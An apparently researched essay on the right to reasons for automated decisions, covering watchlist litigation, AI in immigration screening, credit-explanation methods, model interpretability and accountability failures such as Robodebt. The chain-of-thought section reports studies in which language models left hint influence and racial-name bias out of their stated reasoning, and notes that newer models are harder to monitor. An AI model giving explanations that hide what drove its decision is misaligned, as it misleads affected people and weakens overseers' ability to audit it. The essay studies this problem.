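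Four men who stayed on the list also challenged this procedure and lost. Three had received fairly detailed allegations, including one about weapons training in Somalia. The government told the fourth only that it had "concerns about the nature and purpose" of a trip he had made to Yemen in 2010. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), Judge Raymond Fisher wrote for a federal appeals court that people on the list are normally entitled to all the reasons and the underlying evidence. The government may withhold a reason only if it is classified, truly affects national security and can't safely be summarized or shown to a lawyer with a security clearance. The judges read the secret file on the Yemen trip and concluded that the man could be told nothing more.

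That right is real, but it has a very large exception. When the decision came out, the four men had been unable to fly for more than nine years, and prosecutors had never charged any of them with a crime, according to the ACLU (2019), which represented them.

In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit over the No Fly List to continue even though the government had taken the plaintiff off the list. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, alleged that the government had listed him because he refused to inform on members of his religious community, according to the law firm Dorsey. The government removed him in 2016 and then argued that there was nothing left to sue about, promising not to put him back on the basis of "currently available information". Howe (2024), in *Supreme Court rules No Fly List dispute can go forward*, explains that the court found this promise too weak to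 end the case because the government could still list him again if he did the same things in future. The justices did not rule on the list itself or decide what reasons the government owed him, but they made it harder for the government to avoid such questions by taking a person off the list.

In all these cases, people made the nominations, and the protection that remained after *Kashem* was a judge's private review of the reasons. That review works only if the file contains reasons. If a future nomination rested on a model's risk score, a judge could confirm that the score was high without learning whether the trip to Yemen had affected it.

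### AI in visa and immigration decisions

Public records confirm that US immigration agencies use AI, but the records rarely show what part it played in anyone's case. The Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory for 2025 lists Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph a person and search government databases for the face. It also lists a Palantir tool that summarises and translates tips from the public for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The 2024 inventory included the "Hurricane Score", a rating from 1 to 5 of the risk that someone under ICE supervision will abscond. Officers can consider the score when deciding how closely to monitor that person. The inventories give each system's purpose but not its weights, and the public ones leave out national-security systems.

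ICE awarded Palantir a $30 million contract in April 2025 to build a platform called ImmigrationOS, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens*. US Customs and Border Protection has for years used its Automated Targeting System to compare travellers' details with watchlists and with patterns the agency considers risky. The agency publishes privacy assessments of the system but keeps the patterns secret and doesn't let travellers see how it assessed them.

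Much less is certain about visas. In March 2025 the news site Axios reported that a State Department initiative called "Catch and Revoke" would use AI to search student visa holders' social media for sympathy with Hamas (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *Reported State Department plans to use AI to revoke visas of students*). Three unions then sued, and the United Auto Workers' *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government is using AI to watch visa holders and permanent residents for views it dislikes. The unions' evidence about AI comes largely from press reports, but they also quote an ICE purchasing document that says a tool from the company Penlink can find links that manual searches could not. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America* still listed the case as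 ongoing in November 2026.

The best-documented cases involved a good deal of human work. *Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio* (2026), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, adopts findings from an earlier trial about the arrests of pro-Palestinian students. A team at Homeland Security reviewed about 5,000 names, mostly from Canary Mission, a website that lists people it accuses of hatred of Israel, Jews or the United States. Analysts wrote reports on fewer than 5% of them. The court's account of this process mentions no AI tool.

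It also shows that officials can be unable to state the rule they are applying, even when no software is involved. The senior consular official who wrote recommendations for the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had never received guidance on what counted as antisemitism and relied on what he called a common understanding. A student who wanted to follow the rules could not have learned them from the people applying them. In August 2026 the court held that the two legal provisions behind the policy violate the Constitution when the government uses them against protected speech.

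The students' files became public only in January 2026, months after the arrests, because of the trial. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trial Evidence Reveals Concerted Effort to Deport Noncitizens for Their Political Speech*, the files repeat unverified allegations from groups such as Canary Mission. That same month, according to AIP's *International students and freedom of speech, 2*, the trial judge ordered an unusual remedy for members of the academic associations that had sued. Immigration action against them now counts as retribution for their speech unless the government presents clear evidence to the contrary, so the government loses if it won't give its reasons.

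Far more students lost their legal status through a simple database search. In spring 2025, officials ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through the FBI's national crime database and got roughly 6,400 matches. A match can mean very little, since the database includes people whose charges never led to a conviction. The government then revoked visas and ended thousands of students' immigration records. ICE later restored the records, but the State Department had not restored the visas when a judge let a challenge to the policy proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal*.

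The State Department reported that it revoked more than 100,000 visas in 2025, including 8,000 student visas, and attributed most of the revocations to encounters with the police. AIP's *Developments following reactivations* notes that nobody outside the government knows whether simple database matches still lead to revocations. The government has also kept secret whether AI flagged any particular student, which posts it would flag and how often it is wrong. A student whose visa is revoked therefore can't tell whether to explain a social media post, produce a court record or prove that a police record belongs to somebody else.

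The uncertainty also affects people who have kept their visas. The State Department now requires its officers to check the social media of all applicants for student, exchange and skilled-worker visas. The unions allege that members have deleted accounts, avoided protests and given up union posts. If that is right, people who can't find out which opinions count against them are avoiding whole subjects to be safe.

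### Europe's limits on opaque screening

The European Union's highest court has dealt more directly with secrecy combined with complex models. Under an EU directive, airlines send passengers' names, itineraries and payment details to national police units. Software compares the data with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria", patterns meant to pick out unknown terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human-rights group challenged the system, and the court ruled in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19) in June 2022.

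The court upheld the system within limits. One of them rules out self-learning AI that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention and review. The court reasoned that criteria that keep changing don't fit the term "pre-determined." It also objected to opacity, because if nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger, the officer who must check the match can't do so properly, and the passenger may lose the right to an effective remedy in court, especially against discrimination.

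Insisting on that check was justified, because officers who reviewed the automated matches in 2018 and 2019 found that at least five out of six people flagged were false positives.

The court did not require police to publish the criteria, but a passenger must be able to understand how they work well enough to decide whether to sue. If the passenger sues, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program works. The passenger must have the same opportunity, except where state security is at risk. The judgment is less clear about a model that learns from past data once and then stays fixed. Nothing in such a model changes without human review, but it may be as hard to explain as one that keeps learning, so the court's concern about access to a legal remedy would still apply.

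The EU's AI Act, which came two years later, leaves a larger gap. It doesn't apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. It generally covers police and border systems, and authorities must register many of them once the rules on high-risk systems take effect. But only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read those entries in the EU database, so a traveller could not look up which system had flagged her. The Act does not undo the passenger-data judgment, but someone who doesn't know that a system exists is unlikely to rely on the Act or the judgment.

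### Partial remedies for secret reasons

Governments have good reasons for some of this secrecy. In *Kashem*, the judges worried that disclosure would reveal cooperating witnesses, foreign sources and intelligence methods. A witness whose name gets out may be killed. Screening criteria are also easy to evade once people know them. If police look for travellers who pay cash for one-way tickets, a smuggler can buy a return with a credit card. Even confirming who is on a list can help an armed group, because its members could each ask whether they are listed and the group could send those who are not.

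These arguments are much stronger for some secrets than for others. Someone who has just been turned away at the gate already has good reason to think they are on a list, so refusing to confirm it in a letter protects very little. The files on the pro-Palestinian students dealt largely with protests, articles and social media posts, most of which were already public.

A summary of the reasons is the least burdensome remedy, and its value depends on how much detail the government includes. One of the men in *Kashem* received enough to deny the main allegations point by point. The man who had gone to Yemen could only describe his travels and hope that he had covered whatever worried the government. If the real reason were a model's output, a summary would need to include the facts that raised the score, and the agency might not know which ones did.

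In Britain, a security-cleared barrister called a special advocate can see the secret evidence in some national-security cases and challenge it in a closed hearing, which the person affected and their own lawyers can't attend. But after reading the evidence, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with that person without the court's permission. For example, an advocate who reads that a man met a militant in Sanaa on a certain day can't simply ask him where he was that day.

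In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), a case about the detention of foreign terrorism suspects, the European Court of Human Rights held that detainees must know enough about the allegations to give their advocate useful instructions, and that general assertions are not enough. The sentence about Yemen would probably fail that test, though a ban on flying is less severe than detention. American courts can also show evidence to lawyers with security clearance, and Fisher's opinion endorses this where appropriate. In *Kashem*, the record did not show that any of the men had such a lawyer.

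Closed hearings at least let an independent person see the evidence, and a sceptical judge can demand to know why the government withheld each item. But without an advocate, the judge hears only the government's side. Neither a judge nor a barrister is likely to find a fault in a model by reading about it.

That is the best argument for independent technical inspectors with clearance and access to the system. They could measure how often it flags harmless people, as the European reviews of passenger matches did, and check whether it flags some nationalities more than others. They could also rerun a case with one fact changed, such as leaving out the Yemen trip, to see whether that fact affected the score.

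Inspectors need protection from the government they inspect. Patel wants an expert board modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. That board is an independent US agency with access to classified programmes, and it has already examined facial recognition at airports. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum. Even a protected inspector would mostly find patterns across many cases and report them to officials. The man with the Yemen trip would also need an advocate to take the result of that rerun into the closed hearing and argue from it on his behalf.

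## Can anyone find a model's real reasons, and would they help the person?

Inspectors could rerun a case with one fact changed. Researchers have built software that uses this idea and several others to explain decisions, and banks and insurers already use some of it. Even if secrecy is no obstacle and a lender has the model, its data and capable engineers, it still has to decide what kind of explanation to give a refused customer, and a true explanation may not help the customer much.

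### One refusal, explained three ways

Imagine a lender that scores people on three facts:

score = 2 × income in €10,000s − 3 × missed payments + years at current address

A lender accepts applicants who score at least 10 points. One man earns €30,000 (6 points), has missed one payment (−3) and has lived at his address for two years (+2). He scores 5, so the lender refuses him.

Feature attribution explains the refusal by dividing the result among the facts that produced it, which engineers call features. Each feature gets a number for how far it moved the score, compared with the score of some reference person. For a formula that only adds up weighted features, the number is

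φⱼ(x) = wⱼ × (xⱼ − bⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the applicant's value for feature j, bⱼ is the reference person's value and wⱼ is the feature's weight in the formula. The lender compares the man with its average applicant, who earns €40,000, has missed no payments and has spent four years at the same address.

| Feature | The man | Average applicant | Effect on his score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €30,000 | €40,000 | −2 |
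| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Years at address | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Total score | 5 | 12 | −7 |

The missed payment is the largest single reason. But if the lender deleted it, the man would have only 8 points and would still fail.

In most models, the features' contributions don't simply add up, because the effect of one feature depends on the others. SHAP, a method that some American health insurers use, starts from the reference person's data and switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time. It records how much each switch moves the score and averages the results over every possible order of switching. In symbols, φⱼ(x) is the average of v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S), where S is the set of features already switched and v is the score at that point. LIME, another method, fits a simple formula to the model's results for data close to the applicant's and reports the formula's weights.

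A counterfactual explanation describes the nearest set of data that the lender would have accepted:

x′ = the z that minimises d(x, z), subject to f(z) ≠ f(x)

The function f gives the decision, and d is the distance between two sets of data, which somebody has to choose how to measure. If €10,000 of income, one missed payment and one year at an address each count as one step, the nearest acceptable applicant is two steps away. That applicant earns €40,000, has missed no payments and has spent the same two years at his address, which gives exactly 10 points. The explanation is correct, but if the missed payment was the man's own, he can't undo it.

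Recourse covers only what the applicant can actually do, and the usual aim is to find the cheapest way to succeed:

minimise cost(a), over actions a in A(x) such that f(x + a) = 1

The action set A(x) contains every change this person can make, and f = 1 means approval. The man can't erase the missed payment, and he can add years at his address only by waiting. If he can wait at most one year and wants to need as little extra income as possible, his best option is to stay at his address and earn €20,000 more. He would then have 10 − 3 + 3 = 10 points.

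Few people can raise their income by two thirds in a year, but the calculation allows this unless someone adds a limit. Suppose he manages it, but by then the lender has raised the pass mark to 12. He fails again, although the advice was right when he got it. Lenders have good reasons to change their models, such as a rise in defaults. They could promise to honour their advice for a fixed period, but they would then have to make some loans they now considered too risky.

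### Refusals that nothing can reverse

Some people can do nothing to change a model's decision about them. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to find them. The method lists every version of a person's data that their own actions could produce, then runs the model on each one. If every result is a refusal, the person has no recourse.

A small invented example in the paper shows how this can happen by accident. A lender predicts repayment from two facts: whether someone is 60 or older, and whether they have applied before. On the example's data, the most accurate model refuses only people who are 60 or older and have applied before. Of these 42 people, 15 would have repaid. None of them can become younger or be a first-time applicant again, so their refusal is permanent, even though the lender only wanted accurate predictions.

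The researchers then trained models on three public consumer credit datasets. Between 0.2% and 31.3% of refusals were irreversible, depending on the dataset and type of model. One dataset came from FICO, the American credit-scoring company, and covered 5,842 people. On those data, a logistic regression model, which adds up weighted features much as the man's lender does, left 22.2% of refused applicants with no way to win approval.

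The share of refused applicants left stuck can depend heavily on the type of model. On the largest dataset, with 120,268 people, logistic regression left 15.6% stuck, while a random forest, which combines many decision trees, left only 0.2%. On the smallest, with 1,000 people, the random forest left 28.6% stuck, compared with 7.4% for logistic regression. A lender therefore can't avoid the problem by always using one type of model, but it can run this test before choosing between models that predict about equally well.

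These percentages don't show how often real banks issue irreversible refusals, since the researchers trained the models themselves. For the models they tested, though, the figures are probably too low, because they ruled out only changes that are impossible for everybody, such as getting younger. Someone who can't take a better-paid job because she looks after a parent would still count as able to earn more.

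Software that generates advice often fails to detect these cases. For the logistic model on the FICO data, a program called DiCE gave 34.4% of the people refused impossible advice, such as adding two years of credit history without getting older. It found no changes to suggest for another 42.4%, though about half of them had a way to get approved.

Some decisions should be hard to reverse. Kothari and colleagues point out that a platform doesn't want people to get banned material past its filter by changing a few words. In lending, however, a permanent refusal also prevents the lender from discovering its mistakes, because people who never get a loan can't show that they would have repaid it.

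### Reasons that point the wrong way

American lenders have to tell refused applicants the main reasons for the decision. Lenders typically use SHAP or LIME to score the features and list the highest-scoring ones, according to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024). The federal consumer finance regulator recommends listing no more than four. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun built such lists for the same three datasets and checked whether changing any one of the listed features would have led to approval.

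Changing just one of the features listed in an explanation usually would not help the person. With a logistic model on the FICO data, 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists contained no feature that would have helped if the person had changed it alone.

The two methods did better than that result suggests, because only 41.0% of the people refused could have won approval by changing a single feature. Another 36.8% needed to change at least two at once, and the remaining 22.2% could do nothing. Even a perfect list would therefore have failed 59.0% of them on this measure. SHAP named a useful change for 22.7% of those refused, a little over half of the people for whom one existed. It did better on the largest dataset, where 53.2% of its lists for the logistic model contained a useful change.

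More complex models can also produce advice that nobody would guess. One applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66% but refused them at 55%. For another applicant, who had a monthly income of 4,100, changing income alone would lead to approval only if it fell by at least 581. A letter that listed "income" as a reason would probably send this person looking for a better-paid job. The researchers trained this model with XGBoost, a widely used method for building ensembles. Every standard list they made for it included at least one feature that couldn't lead to approval by itself, stopped working if changed too far, or didn't work in the direction people expect.

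Cheon and colleagues propose scoring each feature by how often changing it would work:

μⱼ(x) = Pr(f(x + a) = 1 | a in Aⱼ(x))

A feature's score is the share of all possible changes to that feature that end in approval. A lender would list only features that score above zero. If a refusal is irreversible, the researchers suggest the lender could withhold the explanation and notify its developers or a regulator.

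That suggestion would help people who want to know what to do next, but it could harm people who need to correct a mistake. If the missed payment on the man's file belongs to a stranger, he needs to know that it counted against him, even though removing it would bring him only to 8 points. Someone refused because of her age can't become younger, but she might have grounds for a discrimination complaint. A lender could send two lists, one of the facts that counted and one of the changes that would work, because each of the two losses that Vredenburgh finds in Josef K.'s case requires a different list.

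### How a lender can pick a convenient explanation

The man's missed payment came out as the main reason because the lender compared him with its average applicant. It could instead have compared him with a typical successful applicant, who might earn €50,000, have missed no payments and have spent four years at the same address. That applicant scores 14. Of the 9 points between them, income accounts for 4, the missed payment for 3 and the address for 2. The main reason is now his income, although neither the man nor the formula has changed.

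Both calculations are correct. A lender worried about a reputation for favouring the well-off could compare the man with the average applicant and tell him about his missed payment, which sounds more like his own fault. Researchers use the word "fairwashing" for picking explanations that make an unfair model look fair. A lender can also choose between explanation methods. SHAP and LIME explained the same model on the FICO data but gave useful lists to different shares of people, so the lists can't all have been the same.

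An explanation can also look convincing when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had run so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. The paper describes similar results in AI, where feature attribution and several other methods can produce plausible explanations for neural networks that have random weights and so have learned nothing.

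One proposal is for researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state how uncertain it is, and test it against alternatives. A lender could do a simple version of this by changing the feature it plans to cite as a reason and checking whether the decision changes as predicted. A refused customer who receives only the final list of reasons can't tell whether anyone ran this check.

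### When a language model writes the reasons

A language model can write an explanation that reads much better than a list of features. Many newer models also write out their working before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. To test whether this text accurately records how the model reached its decision, researchers plant a hint in a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint influenced it, and an accurate account of its reasons would mention the hint.

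Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. Young (2026) recounts the results in *Lie to Me*. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so a reader could not take length or detail as a sign of honesty. When training made models rely more heavily on hints, the models mentioned those hints less than 2% of the time.

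Young repeated the test with 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. Hints changed 10,276 answers. The worst model mentioned the hint in 39.7% of its changed answers, and the best, a newer one from DeepSeek, did so in 89.9%. Stated reasons are thus much more reliable in some models than in others, and a model's maker and training predicted this better than its size. The measurements are rough, though, since three ways of judging the same answers gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

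Another of Young's results matters more for customers. Young found, using a keyword search, that models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. Young suspects that models suppress the information, though final answers may also omit it just because they are shorter. Either way, a bank that sends a customer only the final answer leaves out the more informative part.

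Planted hints are artificial, but similar problems occur without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on ordinary yes-or-no questions. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that require opposite answers, and justifies each with a different argument. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

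*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for details that influenced models' decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions but that the models didn't mention in their reasoning. In the hiring test, five models were influenced by whether an applicant had a Black-sounding name but didn't mention it. Grok 4.1 Fast disclosed the most, often discussing demographic details that other models left out.

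The effects in hiring were about 3% to 5%, so most applicants would have had the same result under a different name. At a large employer, the effect would still change many decisions, and a rejected applicant could not tell from the written reasons whether theirs was one of them.

A model's real reasons may become harder to find as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol was.

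Written reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete. An auditor who reads thousands of chains of thought may find a model that openly marks down older applicants, and that would be good evidence even if the model concealed other things. An applicant has only one letter, and if it doesn't mention their age, they can't conclude that age made no difference.

### Readable models and controlled tests

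Some researchers would avoid these problems by using models that people can read directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that institutions should use such models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain ones that nobody can understand, because readable models often predict about as well on data such as credit records. The man's lender has a readable model. If it published the formula, he could work out his own score, see how much the missed payment lowered it and test any change he liked. He would not need to trust a separate explanation or accept the lender's choice of a reference person.

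A person may be able to read a model and still have no way to change its decision. Logistic regression, used in both credit studies, is among the most readable kinds of model, yet it left more than a fifth of refused applicants in the FICO data without recourse. Those data had 43 features, which an engineer can follow more easily than a customer can. Readable models also work best when someone has already put the relevant facts into a table. If an employer wants software to judge a CV or a cover letter as a whole, a short formula may not be able to do the job.

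Controlled tests, such as the rerun without the trip to Yemen, work on any model. If a tester changes one fact and the decision changes, that fact helped cause the original decision. The tester doesn't need to understand the model or believe anything it writes about itself. The studies of hints and credit decisions depend on this method, which is the most dependable available.

To test whether changing a fact would change a decision, the tester needs the right version of the model. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so the tester also has to repeat each run many times and compare how often it gives each answer. Some facts may matter only in combination, as they did for the 36.8% of refused applicants who needed to change at least two things at once. Somebody also has to think of the right fact to change, although *Biases in the Blind Spot* used software to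 automate part of that search and found a bias about Spanish language ability that earlier work had missed.

The main drawback for a refused applicant is that only the lender, the vendor or an auditor with access can run the test. A bank could give applicants most of what they need by offering an online calculator that lets them change their own data and see the result. It could limit cheating and copying by capping the number of tries and accepting only changes it can verify later.

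### Looking inside the network

Late in 2026, several researchers reported that the inner workings of language models may be easier to understand than most of the field had thought. A language model contains layers of small units called neurons, each of which combines many numbers into one and passes it on. Researchers had largely given up on studying neurons one by one, because a single neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, from an image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that networks have too few neurons to give each concept its own, so they represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons. If so, nobody could interpret a single neuron without first working out how concepts were spread across the whole network.

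Cammarata argues in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this was mostly a mistake. Cammarata helped establish the older view and works at Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of AI models. The cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative signals are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons.

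Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Earlier work by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, supports the general idea. They found that tracing a model's computation takes as few neurons as it does artificial features, which researchers had built to replace neurons.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of individual neurons. Using only a description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. That is impressive, but telling the right passages from random text is a fairly easy test. The paper also found that some neurons do mix meanings.

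*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) looked at both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron responds to text about two otherwise unrelated topics, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or less.

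Some dispute that this amounts to understanding. In *Media Monitor*'s summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI safety, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models.

The number of neurons is also a serious obstacle to a short explanation. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs to process each token (a word or part of one) with almost no loss of accuracy. The smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models needed about 14,000 per token and the largest about 286,000. To process a CV of 500 tokens, the largest model would use neurons more than 140 million times.

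Most of that activity would not affect whether the applicant gets an interview, and tracing methods like Arora's try to find the part that does. But Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get even a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these mostly represent related concepts. A judgment about a whole career probably involves far more neurons. An engineer might be able to interpret every neuron that contributed to a rejection and still be unable to give a reason short enough to put in a letter.

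This research is likely to help auditors before it helps applicants. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons can help an auditor discover hidden behaviour in a retrained model, though they usually detect harmful text less well than software trained for that purpose. An auditor of hiring software could look for neurons that respond to signs of pregnancy, switch them off and see whether the model's recommendations change. This controlled test could reveal a factor that the written reasons leave out.

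The auditor would need access to the model's internal numbers. An employer that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic over the internet doesn't have that access, so it couldn't run such a test even if an applicant asked. The leading companies' own researchers have other priorities, and the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic mainly want to prevent dangerous behaviour by advanced AI. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team turned that year from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to more practical problems. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic.

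A refused borrower can get more from much simpler methods. The man's lender could send him a letter today listing the facts it used and how many points each was worth, so that he could spot a payment that wasn't his. The letter could also give the easiest realistic way for him to reach 10 points and a date until which the pass mark won't change. A lender that uses a language model to judge his bank statements can't give him that list of points. But if it has kept the model and is willing to run the test, it could change the facts he asks about and tell him what happened to the result.

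## Who answers for a decision that no one person made?

If someone who was refused a loan asks the lender to rerun the decision with one fact changed, somebody has to find the old model, run the test and act on the result, but in many organisations nobody has that job. Diffusion of responsibility occurs when so many people and systems share in a decision that no one answers for it. Bureaucracies had this problem long before they used software, and older writing about it helps show which part AI makes worse.

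### Explanations from before AI

Max Weber, the German sociologist who described modern bureaucracy in the early twentieth century, thought its main strength was impersonality. Officials are appointed on merit and apply written rules, so they should treat strangers and relatives alike. This protects people from favouritism, but it also lets every official blame the rules for a harsh result. Weber also expected bureaucracies to be secretive. The *Real Life* essay *Rule by Nobody* quotes his remark that bureaucratic administration "always tends to exclude the public".

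The philosopher Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" because people with a grievance have no one to argue with or put pressure on. American Affairs' *Abstract Systems, Social Trust, and Institutional Legitimacy* gives an ordinary example. The US tax authority told the newspaper columnist Michelle Singletary that she and her husband owed another $11,786, which they disputed. She couldn't reach anyone by phone, at a time when staff were answering only 3% of calls to the main helpline.

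Arendt's phrase describes the experience well, but somebody did write the rules and decide how many people would answer the phones. In a 1980 article, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the difficulty of identifying such people "the problem of many hands". Many officials each contribute a little to a decision, and nobody's contribution looks large enough to justify blame. Thompson rejected both blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone equally. He would ask whether each person's acts or omissions helped to cause the result, and whether that person has a good excuse, such as compulsion or ignorance of something they had no duty to find out.

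In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that leaves nobody to blame. For example, when an airline cancels a flight, passengers complain to an employee at the gate, who has to enforce the airline's policy and can't change it. The managers who wrote the policy never hear the complaints, so they don't find out that it is bad.

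Rules can also make responsibility clearer. Kafka, whose Josef K. never finds anyone who can explain the charge, worked as a lawyer for an accident insurance institute in Prague and wanted stricter procedures there. *Kafka and Organization Studies* (Lohmeyer and Schüßler, 2025) describes his complaints about inspectors who were supposed to record facts about factories but also judged their risk. Because the institute had assigned those tasks to different people, Kafka could say exactly who had overstepped.

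### Six parties to one refusal

Suppose the missed payment that led the bank to refuse the woman a car loan really did belong to a stranger. Without it, she would have scored 530, above the bank's cut-off of 520. At least six parties contributed to the refusal, including the bank, the vendor that sold it the scoring software, and the company whose model the vendor built the software around.

| Party | What it knows | What it can change | Whom it can point to |
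|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Its file links a missed payment to her name | The file | The company that reported the payment |
| Model developer | How well missed payments predicted default in past loans | The weights, for future applicants | The supplier, for the wrong data |
| Vendor | How the product combines the data and the model | The product's settings and warnings | The developer for the model, the bank for the cut-off |
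| Manager who set the cut-off | How many people each cut-off would refuse, and the likely losses | The cut-off, and which refusals get a second look | The vendor's score and the bank's limit on losses |
| Loan officer | Her application and her score | Perhaps this one decision, if the bank allows overrides | The score and the cut-off |
| Complaints desk | That she is unhappy | Very little, beyond passing the complaint on | Everyone above |

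All of these excuses may be true. The data supplier could correct the mistake but doesn't know that she was refused a loan because of it. The loan officer knows about the refusal but may not be able to see the mistake, especially if the vendor keeps its method secret.

The loan officer has a better excuse than the manager by Thompson's test. The manager could have asked the vendor for reasons before buying the software, and could have ordered a check of the file whenever a single missed payment decided the outcome. The bank is the obvious party to answer to the customer, because it chose both the supplier and the vendor and stands to profit from the lending, even if it later recovers its costs from the supplier. But someone inside the bank must still have the job of correcting the mistake, or the customer will get an apology from the complaints desk and no correction.

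AI tends to add parties to this chain. The developer of a general-purpose language model may not know that a bank is using it to judge loan applications. The bank may not know much about the developer either, just as many of the Austrian firms that used AI in human resources couldn't name their supplier.

### The worker who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish worries that blame will instead fall on one person who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

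A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 partly fits this description. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Vasquez bore some of the blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had also made the crash more likely by disabling the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and by reducing the crew from two people to one.

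A loan officer can end up in a similar position if the bank allows overrides but marks officers down whenever a loan they approved against the score defaults. The officer then has good reason to follow the score. When a refusal turns out to be wrong, the bank can still say the officer was free to ignore the score. The officer takes the blame, and nobody has to reconsider the cut-off or the way the bank evaluates its staff.

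### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare benefits. A royal commission, an inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on the system in July 2023. The commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how the system worked.

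Under Australian law, the benefit depended on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. The tax office had only the total that an employer had reported, often for a whole year. Robodebt spread that total evenly:

assumed fortnightly income = reported income ÷ number of fortnights in the period

Suppose a man earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and is unemployed for the other half of the year. He claims benefits only while unemployed and truthfully reports earning nothing. The system divides his A$13,000 by 26 and counts it as A$500 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, he appears to have been overpaid A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights he was out of work. The government demands A$2,600 that he doesn't owe, and could add a 10% penalty.

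The error was easy to foresee. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford says it had long been known that many people on benefits have irregular work.

The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had compared its records with tax data for years. Its staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year, contacting the person and, if needed, asking the employer for details. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years with as little staff time as possible. It also reversed the burden of proof. If recipients couldn't explain a discrepancy, the system treated the average as their income.

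Some people had to account for earnings from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. The department left the compliance team's phone number off its letters so that people would respond online. In its trials, only about 40% of people had made contact at all. By late January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those it had processed. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, and people who had confirmed their annual income online had not been warned that the system would average it.

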